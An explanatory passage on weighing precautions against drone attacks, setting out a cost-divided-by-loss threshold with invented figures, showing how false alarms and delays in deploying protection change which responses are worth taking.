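Some warnings will be false alarms. When people in New Jersey reported mysterious drones in late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips, which yielded about 100 leads. Federal agencies found that people had seen lawful drones, planes, helicopters and stars, and found no threat to the public. But the attorney general said that in June 2026 the FBI arrested five men accused of planning to use drones carrying explosives near a martial arts event at the White House. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands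 federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) reports both cases and notes that the government gave no names or supporting details for the second.

A precaution is worth taking if the probability of an attack is higher than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent if the attack happened. The figures below are invented, with injuries counted at whatever value a government uses in its other safety decisions.

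| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented if an attack comes | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief police and test defences | $0.2 million | $5 million | 4% |
| Protect the largest events for a year | $4 million | $20 million | 20% |
| Suspend some drone sales | $15 million | $30 million | 50% |

In the earlier invented example, the chance of an attack in the coming year was 10% with no warning sign, 31% after one sign and 64% after two independent ones. At those odds, briefing the police is worthwhile before any sign appears, protecting events is worthwhile after one, and suspending sales is worthwhile only after two. Out of 100 single-sign warnings, 69 would be false alarms. Protecting events after all 100 would cost $400 million and prevent $620 million of losses, while suspending sales after all 100 would cost $1.5 billion and prevent $930 million.

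Delay raises the probability of attack needed to justify protection. Suppose the attack is equally likely to come at any point in the year after the warning, and the protection for events takes seven months to arrive. It is then in place for only five months and prevents an average of $8.3 million instead of $20 million. If it still costs $4 million, it is worthwhile only when the probability of an attack is above 48%, so a single sign no longer justifies it. A government that already has the equipment and legal powers can justify responding to weaker warnings, even though more of them will be false alarms.
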